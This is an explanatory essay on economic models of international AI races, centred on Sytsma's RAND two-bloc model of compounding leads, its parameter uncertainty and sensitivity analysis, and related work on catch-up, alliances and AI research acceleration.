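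Whether a distant follower leaves or keeps going depends on the ordinary benefits of knowledge, apart from the prize. The countries split the benefits of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what only it knows. Suppose research costs 1 per period and has a one-in-four chance of producing a discovery, and a benefit next period is worth 95 percent of the same benefit now. Ignoring accidents, a country with no hope of winning breaks even if each discovery brings it 0.21 per period, because the discovery is then worth about 4 in total and a one-in-four chance of it covers the research cost. A distant follower leaves if the benefits are smaller than this and keeps going if they are larger, since the research then pays for itself even without the prize.

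The leader may also persuade the follower to leave by sharing older discoveries, much as countries with nuclear weapons offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build such weapons. Both types of exit leave one country in the race but have opposite effects on the ordinary benefits. Suppose the leader starts with four discoveries and the follower with two, and the leader then makes 16 more.

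| | Leader's discoveries | Follower's discoveries | Follower's share of ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Follower leaves without a deal | 20 | 2 | 5% |
| Follower leaves in return for older discoveries | 20 | 18 | 45% |

A deal has to suit both countries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both countries accept the deal. When it is three or more, the leader refuses, because it is likely to win anyway. If the ordinary benefits are also large enough to keep the follower researching, a wide gap can prolong the race instead of ending it.

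A follower may also gamble instead of racing normally or leaving. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models countries that can deploy a powerful technology before they fully understand it. Doing so could win the race immediately but risks a disaster that harms both sides. A follower holds back if it has little chance of success, but may take the gamble if it is more capable and regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as the disaster. Its recklessness can push the leader to take more risks too.

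## When a lead compounds: the two-bloc AI model

In Stafford and Trager's model, a country that falls behind in an AI race can decide to leave it. Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, removes that choice. Sytsma uses it to examine whether economic feedback would widen or close the gap between two blocs, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any work that people do. He calls the leader's position a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, but the model measures only income, not military power.

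### Three gaps that affect one another

The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (x), in the deployment of AI across the economy (z), and in hardware such as chips and data centres (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year according to

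change in x = φ + λ_x x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ × (z − h, when z is larger)

change in h = ψ + μy + λ_h h

where y is the gap in income per person.

| Term | What it represents | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ_x | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
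| λ_z | Catching up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | Catching up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Extra deployment that better technology makes possible | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Strength of the brake when hardware is scarce | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The first equation uses the smaller of z and h because a bloc learns only from AI systems it has the hardware to run. If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, the last term in the second equation slows the growth of deployment.

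The income gap also depends on ordinary capital such as factories. If k is the capital gap,

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Sytsma simulates two capital regimes. With fast capital, investment immediately follows productivity, so k equals y and the income gap is x + z. With slow capital, investment takes years to catch up. If technology and deployment together make the leader three times as productive as the follower, its income is three times the follower's under fast capital but starts at only about 2.2 times under slow capital.

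### Which leads close and which widen

Whether a lead lasts depends on what happens after the head start has faded. If hardware is plentiful, the first two equations then reduce to

change in x = λ_x x + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

Suppose both gaps grow at the same rate, r, so that the changes are rx and rz. Rearranging gives (r − λ_x)x = βz and (r − λ_z)z = ρx. Multiplying these together and cancelling x and z leaves

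(r − λ_x)(r − λ_z) = βρ

This equation has two solutions, and the larger one determines the long run:

r = (λ_x + λ_z)/2 + √[((λ_x − λ_z)/2)² + βρ]

The gaps close if r is negative, which requires two conditions:

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ

The first condition is that the forces that close gaps outweigh any that widen them when each gap acts only on itself. The second is that they are also strong enough to overcome the feedback between technology and deployment. Neither condition depends on the size of the head start.

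If λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.1, r is −0.1 and the gaps halve about every seven years. Raising β and ρ to 0.3 makes r +0.1, and the gaps then double about every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio between the blocs, so a tenfold lead becomes hundredfold after one doubling and ten-thousandfold after two.

### Three routes to divergence

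If λ_x is positive, AI speeds its own improvement, so a technology lead makes further progress faster. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. λ_z is always negative in the simulations, so a positive λ_x makes λ_x λ_z negative. The product then cannot exceed βρ, so the lead grows even if λ_x is only slightly positive.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up as AI improves, even without more researchers or computing power. They estimate that this requires each one-unit rise in an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and it appears to be rising.

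For λ_x to be positive, acceleration must both sustain itself and outweigh the knowledge that spreads to the follower. By this rough estimate, the first route is closed for now. But AI is already making research faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR estimated that one leading developer was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The gap between developers would still not widen if rivals sped up just as much.

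**Learning from deployment.** A leader can also pull away when λ_x is negative, if

βρ > λ_x λ_z

Wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to more use. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It resembles the feedback in urn models, but works through the quality of the technology instead of the number of customers.

**Income reinvested in hardware.** When hardware is scarce, the amount of AI that the leader can run depends on h. With fast capital, the income gap is then x + h, and the equations for technology and hardware become

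change in x = λ_x x + βh

change in h = μx + (λ_h + μ)h

These have the same form as the earlier pair, with μ in place of ρ and λ_h + μ in place of λ_z. When λ_x is negative, the lead therefore grows if

βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. This could happen even if the two blocs' best models were almost equally good, as the best American and Chinese models are. MeriTalk reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though this figure doesn't reflect their size.

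Sytsma illustrates the possible outcomes with four sets of parameter values. Putting them into the formula for r gives the yearly growth of the gaps under fast capital:

| Scenario | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: weak feedback, rapid catch-up | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap: moderate feedback and catch-up | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel: very strong learning from deployment | +70% | +15% |
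| Intelligence explosion: λ_x of 0.1 | +14% | Hardware stays plentiful |

In the "stable gap" scenario, the gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware and the same parameters, the lead would grow without limit. In all three scenarios where hardware can be scarce, scarcity makes the leader pull away more slowly or lose its lead sooner, although Sytsma describes it as a potential moat for the leader.

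### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma combined four lengths of head start (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) with the two capital regimes and ran each of the eight combinations 500 times. Every run covers 20 years and draws its parameters at random, with all values in a range equally likely. The leader keeps its full advantage for the chosen period, and then the advantage fades. An advantage of 1 a year for two years would by itself make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

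Nothing random happens within a run, so the follower never has a lucky breakthrough. It can't overtake the leader, because the equations can shrink the gap between them but never reverse it.

Sytsma classifies a run as convergent if its parameters make gaps close over the long term and as divergent if they make gaps widen. A separate category covers divergent runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's by year 20.

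| Head start | Convergent, fast capital | Convergent, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

Overall, 21 percent of runs converge and 51 percent reach a 100-fold gap. These proportions depend heavily on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more likely but has no clear effect on how many runs converge. The small differences in the convergent columns are about what chance would produce with 500 runs per combination.

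The remaining 28 percent of runs are divergent but do not reach a 100-fold gap. In these runs, the leader's income at year 20 averages only 1.3 times the follower's. If the blocs have equal populations, their shares of combined income are 57 and 43 percent, and the effective number is 1.97. With a 100-fold gap, the shares would be 99 and 1 percent, and the effective number would be 1.02.

Classifying all divergent runs as decisive economic advantages therefore groups near-equality with near-monopoly. Suppose a leader starts with 19 percent more income than the follower and the gap grows by 2 percent a year. After 20 years, the leader's income is 30 percent higher than the follower's. At that pace, it would need more than another 140 years to reach a 100-fold gap, and the model's parameters are unlikely to stay constant for that long.

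Sytsma acknowledges that the 100-fold threshold is arbitrary, but lowering it to 50-fold would raise the share of runs that meet it by only about one percentage point. A gap that is already 50-fold and still growing quickly soon reaches 100-fold.

### What drove the largest gaps

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma attributes 1,942 to an intelligence explosion, 80 to reinvestment in hardware and two to the development flywheel. The 1,942 include every such run with a positive λ_x, even if learning from deployment or reinvestment also contributed, so this figure is an upper limit on the number that self-improving AI caused on its own.

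The flywheel is rare because hardware runs short. With the chosen ranges, about six in seven draws with a negative λ_x satisfy the flywheel's formula, βρ > λ_x λ_z, although Sytsma says in a companion post that it needs a very narrow set of conditions. In the flywheel scenario above, deployment grows so quickly that the hardware gap would settle at only about a fifth of the deployment gap. Hardware then becomes scarce, and further growth depends on reinvestment. The RAND report likewise describes the flywheel as a plausible way for divergence to start and reinvestment as what sustains it.

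Self-improving AI also produces large gaps sooner. The median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions take about three years.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent these outcomes. In the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma went back to the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's and introduced one of two policies.

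- **Full-stack denial** restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. At medium strength, it lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02, reduces learning and reinvestment by a fifth, and increases the hardware brake by 40 percent.
- **Ecosystem containment** uses measures such as technical standards and procurement rules to limit the adoption of the leader's AI in other countries. At medium strength, it reduces ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λ_z by 0.02.

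The weak versions make half of these changes and the strong versions one and a half times as much.

| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 67% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

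Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion because it weakens several links in the loop between income, hardware and learning. When AI improves itself, denial must make λ_x negative to stop the main source of divergence, but even strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, and the simulations include values as high as 0.50. In the runs that still reach a 100-fold gap, strong denial delays it by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

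Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the intelligence-explosion runs, where early use of strong denial prevents about 25 percent of 100-fold gaps. It fits the runs without an explosion less well. In those, denial that starts after the leader has a fivefold advantage still works 93 percent of the time if it is strong, but only 30 percent if it is weak. Starting strong denial somewhat earlier makes little difference.

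These results assume that the follower can carry out the policy and that it costs nothing. A country with a fifth of its rival's income may struggle to cut that rival off from chips, unless it controls an essential part of the supply chain or has powerful allies.

### Sytsma's assumptions and defence

The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Sytsma defends this as a limiting case that matches common definitions of AGI, and works out another version in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes. Suppose AI provides nine times as much labour as people do. With perfect substitution, using 1 percent more AI raises a bloc's effective labour by 0.90 percent. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, so that AI replaces people less easily, the increase is 0.75 percent. Deployment then contributes less to the income gap, but the lead can still grow.

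Several other assumptions keep the model simple: the economy produces a single good, one number stands for all hardware, saving rates are fixed, markets are competitive and AI never escapes human control. Sytsma says the model is meant to identify the conditions under which leads widen, not to predict actual income gaps. The report also argues that the possibility of a decisive advantage comes from several feedbacks acting together and doesn't depend on any single assumption.

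As a check, Sytsma changed the main parameters in each of the four scenarios by 20 percent in either direction. At least 80 of the 81 combinations tested for each scenario produced the same type of outcome. This supports the claim that a lead can compound in more than one way. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen, because these uncertain parameters could be wrong by far more than 20 percent.

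The model also leaves out trade, which could help the follower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country leading in AI would still need foreign workers, factories and raw materials. For example, if American AI designed robots for German factories to build, much of the new physical technology would be in Germany. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

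Knowledge may also spread much faster than Sytsma allows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. This learning alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months, compared with 2.3 years for the fastest catch-up in Sytsma's simulations. The contrast shows that the speed of diffusion is unsettled, although the two models measure technology differently and Gan's rate comes from a scenario, not data.

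### From two blocs to several

Sytsma's RAND model has only two blocs, which can end up equal or with one far ahead, so it can't be used to test whether a third would survive. The analysis below extends the model to more blocs. It assumes plentiful hardware, equal populations and the same growth rate, r, for the income gap between every pair of blocs.

If r is negative, every gap closes and all the blocs end up equal. If r is positive, every gap widens, including the one between first and second place, so the leader's share of total income approaches 100 percent. These rules cannot produce a permanent few-player outcome unless two blocs are exactly tied for first place.

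Suppose bloc A starts with 20 percent more income than B, and B with 20 percent more than C.

| | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.9 |
| Gaps halve every five years: year 20 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Gaps double every five years: year 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Gaps double every five years: year 20 | 95% | 5% | 0.3% | 1.1 |

At year 10 of the diverging race, a few contestants still have large shares, but A is already on its way to taking nearly the whole market. This stage can last much longer if the two leaders start close together. If A starts only 2 percent ahead of B, and B starts 50 percent ahead of C, their shares at year 20 are 58 percent, 42 percent and less than 0.1 percent. A would have more than 99 percent by year 40, but if the simulation stopped at year 20, the result could be mistaken for a lasting duopoly.

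Under different rules, several large blocs can coexist permanently, for example if one has a lasting advantage but the blocs otherwise tend to converge. In Sytsma's model the head start fades, but suppose A keeps an advantage in technology of 0.1 a year, λ_x is −0.2 and there is no other feedback. The gap settles at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which makes A's technology about 1.65 times as good as its rivals'. If income is proportional to technology, A has 45 percent of the total and the others have 27 percent each. Gan's follower can similarly stay in the race, because it learns more from the leader as the gap between them widens.

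Catch-up could strengthen as the gap widens, perhaps because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Small leads would then grow while large ones stopped growing. Sytsma notes that this would turn a lead that grows forever into a very large but finite one. Concentration then depends on the size of that final lead. If the gaps in the three-bloc example stop growing when A has twice the income of each rival, the final shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If they stop growing only when A has 20 times the income of each rival, A ends up with 91 percent.

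Catching up could also get harder as the gap widens. Mellacher's industry simulations include a penalty that makes distant technologies harder to copy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems replace the human staff who know a developer's secrets. In that case, a large lead would be even safer than Sytsma's equations suggest.

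**Knowledge shared within an alliance.** If A and B exchange technology but keep it from C, the gap between A and B halves every five years, while the gap between their average (measured in logarithms) and C doubles every five years. With the starting incomes in the table, the shares of A, B and C at year 20 are 50, 49 and 1 percent. This few-player outcome lasts as long as the alliance does.

Alliances can also change who wins. In Forethought's analysis, larger economies grow faster, and countries that trade extensively grow as though they were one economy. If three separate blocs have 40, 35 and 25 percent of world output, the largest eventually outgrows the others. If the two smaller ones form a trading bloc, they have 60 percent and outgrow the largest. By the essay's estimate, the United States produces about a quarter of world output alone and more than half together with its allies.

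A winning alliance might later split for the same reason it formed. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them unite and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold an alliance together, as could AI-enabled agreements that make it impossible to leave.

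## How uncertain parameters shape the results

Just over half of the runs of Sytsma's two-bloc model end with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower. The only randomness is in the parameters the computer draws at the start of each run, so that fraction depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for them. Such gaps could be fairly uncommon under the same equations with different, equally defensible ranges.

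### Luck, ignorance and the wrong equations

In Scherer's simulation of 50 firms, growth rates had a standard deviation of 16 percent. Even someone who knew that figure exactly couldn't predict which firm would end up largest. Statisticians call this kind of chance aleatory uncertainty. Not knowing whether the figure should be 16 percent or 10 is epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains. Records of past growth would help researchers estimate the standard deviation, but wouldn't make next year's luck any more predictable.

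The equations may also be wrong. For example, no choice of parameters in Sytsma's model would produce a race in which the follower gives up.

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out that the type of uncertainty determines what a result can represent. Suppose 60 percent of runs end in monopoly. That figure describes how much luck matters if only the events differ between runs, but if only the parameters differ, it describes how the researcher spread the draws over values that nobody knows.

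### Two loops instead of one

Many simulations draw new events and new parameters in every run, which mixes uncertainty about chance events with uncertainty about the parameters. If firm A wins half the runs of such a simulation, it may have an even chance whatever the parameters are, and then nobody can predict the winner better than by tossing a coin. Or it may always win with half of the parameter values and never with the others, in which case measuring the parameters would be enough to predict the winner.

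Nested simulation separates these cases:

1. Draw one set of parameters.
2. Keep it fixed, run the race many times with different random events, and record how often A wins.
3. Return to step 1 and draw another set.

*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) calls this two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo, and suggests that a decision-maker consider learning more about the parameters if they turn out to be a large source of uncertainty. Suppose the unknown parameter has two equally likely values, and A wins 90 percent of the time with one and 10 percent with the other. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the outcome is

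0.25 = 0.09 (luck) + 0.16 (the parameter)

so ignorance of the parameter accounts for 64 percent of it. The researcher can also report that A's chance of winning is either 10 or 90 percent, which is more useful than the overall 50. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes software that displays such results as a "probability box", a band that shows how far the odds move as the parameters change.

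The method takes a lot of computation, since 500 sets of parameters with 1,000 races each make 500,000 runs. But according to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020), too few sets of parameters make the results erratic, and too few runs per set make them biased. The bias arises because chance differences between sets look like effects of the parameters. If A's true chance of winning is always 50 percent but the researcher runs only ten races per set, A will win three of ten with some sets and seven with others, and the parameters will seem to matter when they don't. Sytsma avoids these problems because a model without random events needs only one run per set.

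The outer draws can also bunch up by chance. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by dividing each parameter's range into one equally likely slice per draw and sampling once from each slice. Sytsma draws λ_x, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth, from −0.30 to 0.50. With eight Latin hypercube draws, each slice is 0.1 wide, so three draws are always negative and five positive. Independent random draws, which Sytsma used, would give that split only 28 percent of the time.

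With several parameters, the method divides each parameter's range into slices and pairs the slices at random. Four draws of two parameters are like four rooks placed on a four-by-four chessboard so that none can take another. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) recommends the method because it samples a model's behaviour efficiently over the whole range of inputs. The method guarantees even coverage of each parameter's range but not of the combinations of parameters, because all four rooks could land on the diagonal.

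Uncertainty about the equations is harder to sample because nobody has a list of all the possible equations. A researcher can run a few versions of the model and report each separately, as Sytsma did with fast and slow capital. Engineers sometimes go further. In a bending-beam example, *Safety-margin-based design and redesign considering mixed epistemic model uncertainty* (2019) treats the difference between a simple theory and a more detailed one as an unknown function, estimates it from test data, and draws many plausible versions of it. Technology races have no trusted detailed model to compare a simple one with.

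### From a smooth range to two clusters

Parameters spread evenly over a range don't necessarily produce outcomes that are evenly spread. A single equation is enough to show why. Suppose two blocs have equal populations, the leader starts with 22 percent more income (a logarithmic gap of 0.2), and the gap grows at a constant rate r:

gap after t years = 0.2 × e^(rt)

| Growth rate of the gap, r | Leader's income relative to the follower's, year 20 | Leader's share of income |
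|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 0.15 | 56 | 98% |
| 0.20 | 55,000 | over 99.9% |

If r is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, the leader ends with less than 60 percent of income in 42 percent of runs and more than 90 percent in 48 percent of runs. Fewer than one run in twenty ends with a share between 70 and 85 percent, so the average share of 77 percent misleadingly suggests a strong leader with a substantial rival.

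The clusters form because r = 0 is the threshold between closing and widening gaps, and only values slightly above it leave the leader in the middle at year 20. The share of runs in the middle falls from 42 percent after five years to 11 percent after 20 and 5 percent after 40. A short simulation of the same race would therefore show a broad spread of outcomes and little sign of the later split.

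Sytsma's full model has more parameters, but its results are distributed similarly, and most runs end either near equality or with a gap of more than 100-fold.

### What the RAND ranges assume

The range for λ_x matters most, since a positive value makes a technology lead feed on itself. For the lower limit of −0.30, Sytsma starts from the standard assumption that research loses about 15 percent of its value each year, and allows for faster catch-up. The upper limit has no historical precedent, so Sytsma builds it from guesses about automated AI research:

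upper limit = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Here 1.4 is the recent yearly growth in the logarithm of AI software efficiency, equivalent to efficiency doubling every six months. Automation multiplies that growth by m, a fraction s of software progress counts towards the quality of the technology, and the leader keeps a fraction θ of the speed-up after rivals copy what they can. Sytsma sets m to 4, s to one half and θ to one quarter, which gives 0.53, and rounds it down to 0.5.

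Other guesses would move the limit a long way, and with it the fraction of draws that are positive before any run starts.

| Speed-up, m | Part that stays with the leader, θ | Upper limit of λ_x | Draws that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.5 (Sytsma's choice) | 62.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.21 | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.18 | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.05 | 78% |

The formula and λ_x also have different units, because the formula calculates how much the technology gap widens each year, whereas λ_x multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λ_x of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 widens by 0.1 a year and a gap of 4 widens by 2. Part of the apparent uncertainty about λ_x is therefore uncertainty about which equation to use, since the same evidence could instead enter the model as a constant yearly advantage,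 which produces a lead that levels off if catch-up is proportional to the gap.

### Changing the weight on self-improvement

Sytsma's published counts can be used to separate the effect of the range from the effect of the equations, although the RAND report doesn't do so. λ_x was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should be positive in 62.5 percent of runs (0.5/0.8), or about 2,500 of the 4,000, and negative in about 1,500. The gap reached 100-fold in 1,942 runs with a positive λ_x and 82 with a negative one, which is about 78 percent of the positive draws and 5 percent of the negative ones.

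If w is the weight a reader gives to positive values, the overall share of runs with a 100-fold gap is

0.055 + 0.722w

| Weight on positive values of λ_x | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI progress speeds itself up enough to outpace diffusion should therefore replace 51 percent with about 24 percent, even though the equations stay the same.

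This calculation assumes that the rates within the two groups stay at 78 and 5 percent, but they might not. A sceptic who doubts that λ_x is positive probably also doubts that it is as high as 0.4, and small positive values take longer to produce a huge gap. As a rough illustration, if λ_x alone determined whether a positive draw produced a huge gap, a rate of 78 percent would put the cut-off at about 0.11. If positive values went no higher than 0.25, only 55 percent of them would exceed that cut-off. The sceptic's figure should therefore be somewhat below 24 percent, but an accurate figure would require new runs.

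### Measuring which parameters matter

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of a model's results among its parameters. The first-order index of a parameter is the fraction of the variance that comes from that parameter alone:

1. Fix the parameter at one value and average the result over all the others.
2. Repeat for every value in its range, and calculate the variance of those averages.
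3. Divide by the total variance of the result.

In Sytsma's development flywheel, for example, the strength of the loop is βρ, where β is learning from deployment and ρ is the extra deployment that better technology makes possible. Both parameters range from 0 to 1, and the variance of βρ is 7/144. With β fixed, the average of βρ is β/2, whose variance is 1/48, or 3/144. The first-order index of β is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry ρ has the same index.

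The remaining 1/7 comes from the interaction between β and ρ, since β has no effect when ρ is zero and a large effect when ρ is 1. Adding this interaction to a parameter's first-order index gives its total-order index, which is 4/7 here. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces the total-order index to Homma and Saltelli (1996).

Thresholds make interactions larger. Suppose a lead compounds only if β and ρ are both above one half, which happens in a quarter of draws. Each parameter then has a first-order index of 1/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, which first-order indices don't capture.

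Sytsma doesn't report Sobol indices, but the counts above imply that the first-order index of λ_x is at least 0.49, because whether λ_x is positive accounts for about 49 percent of the variance in whether a run reaches a 100-fold gap. By contrast, lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the proportion of runs with a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point. Widening the range for capital depreciation from 7–12 percent a year to 1–25 percent also made no material difference.

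A sensitivity index depends on the sampling range as well as the model. If positive values of λ_x had a weight of only 5 percent, the sign of λ_x would account for 30 percent of the variance instead of 49, even though the equations would be unchanged.

### When parameters move together

Sytsma draws every parameter independently. In reality, some of them are probably correlated, because secrets that leak easily would speed up catch-up in both technology and deployment. Correlation can change how often extreme outcomes occur even if each parameter keeps the same range. With independent draws, βρ exceeds 0.5 in 15 percent of cases. That share would rise to 29 percent if β and ρ were always equal, and fall to zero if one were high whenever the other was low (ρ = 1 − β).

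When parameters are correlated, their Sobol' indices may also no longer represent shares of the variance. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) gives an example with two parameters whose correlation is c. Each has a first-order index of (1 + c)/2, and their interaction index is −c. At a correlation of 0.6, the indices are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, which still add up to 1, but a negative number can't be a share of the variance. Each first-order index includes variance explained through that parameter's correlation with the other, and the negative interaction index subtracts what is counted twice.

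First-order indices can still help researchers decide which parameter to measure next, because they identify the one that would reduce the variance most if it were fixed (*Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs*, 2008). For dividing the variance among the parameters, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Sobol indices with Shapley effects, which average each parameter's contribution over the orders in which the parameters could become known. In the example, each parameter explains 0.8 of the variance if it comes first and the remaining 0.2 if it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

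### Looking for conditions instead of odds

Some researchers think nobody should assign probabilities to the parameters in cases like this. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says that deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its parameters or how to value the outcomes. All three are unknown or disputed in AI races.

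In scenario discovery, a researcher runs the model with parameters spread widely over their ranges, marks the runs that end in some outcome of interest, and searches for simple conditions that most of those runs share. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied an early version of the method to water management in California. A common search method, PRIM, starts with the full range of every parameter and repeatedly trims the thin slice whose removal most raises the proportion of marked runs among those that remain.

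*REDS* (2019) describes the two usual measures of how well a set of conditions identifies runs with a given outcome. Density is the proportion of runs meeting the conditions that have the outcome, and coverage is the proportion of runs with the outcome that meet the conditions. When the outcome is a 100-fold gap in Sytsma's model, the single condition "λ_x is positive" has a density of about 78 percent and a coverage of 96 percent (1,942 of 2,024 runs). Requiring λ_x to be above 0.1 would probably raise the density and lower the coverage.

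A rule like this depends less on the assumed odds than an overall frequency does, so people who disagree about those odds could still agree on what to watch for. If positive values had a weight of 25 percent, and the rates within each group stayed fixed, coverage would fall to 83 percent but density wouldn't change.

The method belongs to a wider approach described in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. Lempert (2019) writes there that the approach uses computation to make better decisions, not better predictions. In a presentation, Lempert describes thousands to millions of runs as stress tests of proposed policies. Sytsma's tests of the follower's policies are closest to this use. Sytsma reports results separately for runs with and without self-improving AI, so a government can use them whichever case it thinks is more likely.

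### Are the frequencies probabilities?

Sytsma doesn't offer the results as forecasts. But the RAND report describes decisive outcomes as "common but not universal" in its simulations, and a reader could easily mistake 51 percent for the odds of a 100-fold gap.

The case against doing so is that the ranges are deliberately wide, and a wide range isn't neutral. Raising the upper limit of λ_x to include an extreme possibility also gives that possibility more weight. Sytsma lets β and ρ go as high as 1 because no evidence exists. Limiting both to 0.3 would cut the share of negative-λ_x draws that meet the flywheel's condition from about six in seven to about one in three. "Equally likely" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to values of λ_x or to halving times. Half of Sytsma's negative values of λ_x imply that a technology gap would halve in less than 4.6 years if nothing else affected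 it. A researcher who treated every halving time from 2.3 to 23 years as equally likely would put half of the draws above 12.7 years.

One argument for attaching probabilities to parameter ranges is that decision-makers have to act on some view of the odds, and will supply their own if researchers give none. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this argument about emissions scenarios without probabilities, which he thought let people play up the extremes. Bayesian statistics also offers a respectable way to turn ranges into probabilities. A distribution over an unknown parameter expresses a degree of belief, and running the simulation with values drawn from it shows what that belief implies about the outcome.

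Sytsma's 51 percent can be read as a Bayesian probability only for someone who gives five-to-three odds that λ_x is positive and also accepts the other ranges and the equations. Sytsma chose the ranges to explore possibilities and does not endorse those odds. The rates of 78 and 5 percent are more useful because readers can combine them with their own view of λ_x, though both rates still depend on the ranges for the other parameters.

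### What METR's evidence can narrow

Evidence could replace some of this guesswork. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, bears on m, the speed-up from automated research. A METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main public measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

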